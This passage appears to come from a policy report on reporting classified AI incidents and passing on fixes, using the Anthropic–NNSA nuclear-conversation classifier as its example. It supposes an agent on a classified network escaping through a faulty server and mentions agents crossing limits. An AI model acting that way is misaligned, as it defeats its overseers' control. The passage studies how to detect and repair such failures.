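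Any of these bodies could write an unclassified summary of an incident. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former AI centre, told DefenseScoop that he used to discuss testing openly without giving away anything sensitive, because he felt he owed people an account of it. A summary could include the model involved, the kind of limit the agent crossed, the safeguard that failed and whether anyone had tested the repair, but leave out the mission, place and date. Officials could agree on this format in advance to avoid arguing about every sentence after each incident. They would still have to check the summaries as a set, because a series of them might reveal where the military was using AI most heavily.

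### Passing on a fix without the secret

A laboratory can sometimes make its model safer without knowing what happened. Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its launch on August 21, 2025, about 16 months after the NNSA began testing Claude.

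FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how the NNSA listed signs that a conversation might be dangerous and Anthropic based a classifier on the list. The developers tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, so they did not need real users' conversations, and the NNSA then checked whether the prompts had been classified correctly. A company can use such a list without learning the weapons science behind each entry, and the agency can correct the classifier's mistakes without fully explaining them.

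According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, and the company has deployed it on Claude's traffic. At that accuracy, it would make about a dozen errors on 300 prompts. Real conversations may be harder to judge than invented ones, and FedScoop notes that the classifier can flag harmless users. Anthropic writes that early results from real traffic suggest the classifier works well, but this is the company's own assessment.

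In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, Khlaaf raises the more basic objection that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. A model can't repeat a secret it never learned, but it could still help someone combine public facts into something dangerous, which is why officials sometimes classify collections of individually harmless details. Outsiders can't judge whether the classifier catches such cases, because that depends on the NNSA's list.

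The same approach could work for some incidents. Suppose an agent on a classified network escapes through a faulty software server. The agency could tell the laboratory which kind of server was at fault and supply invented tasks designed to elicit the same escape. The laboratory could retrain the model on an ordinary network. The agency could then test the new version on the classified network and report only how often it escaped.

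This would work less well for a habit the model learned in training. The laboratory would have to search its training data for the habit's origin, and a vague description of the behaviour could lead it to search the wrong data. It would also have to trust that the invented tasks resembled the real incident. Sixteen months would be much too long to wait for a warning about an agent already in use elsewhere.

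Anthropic said in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, as a blueprint for any developer that wanted to work with the NNSA. This plan does not show that another laboratory had adopted the approach.
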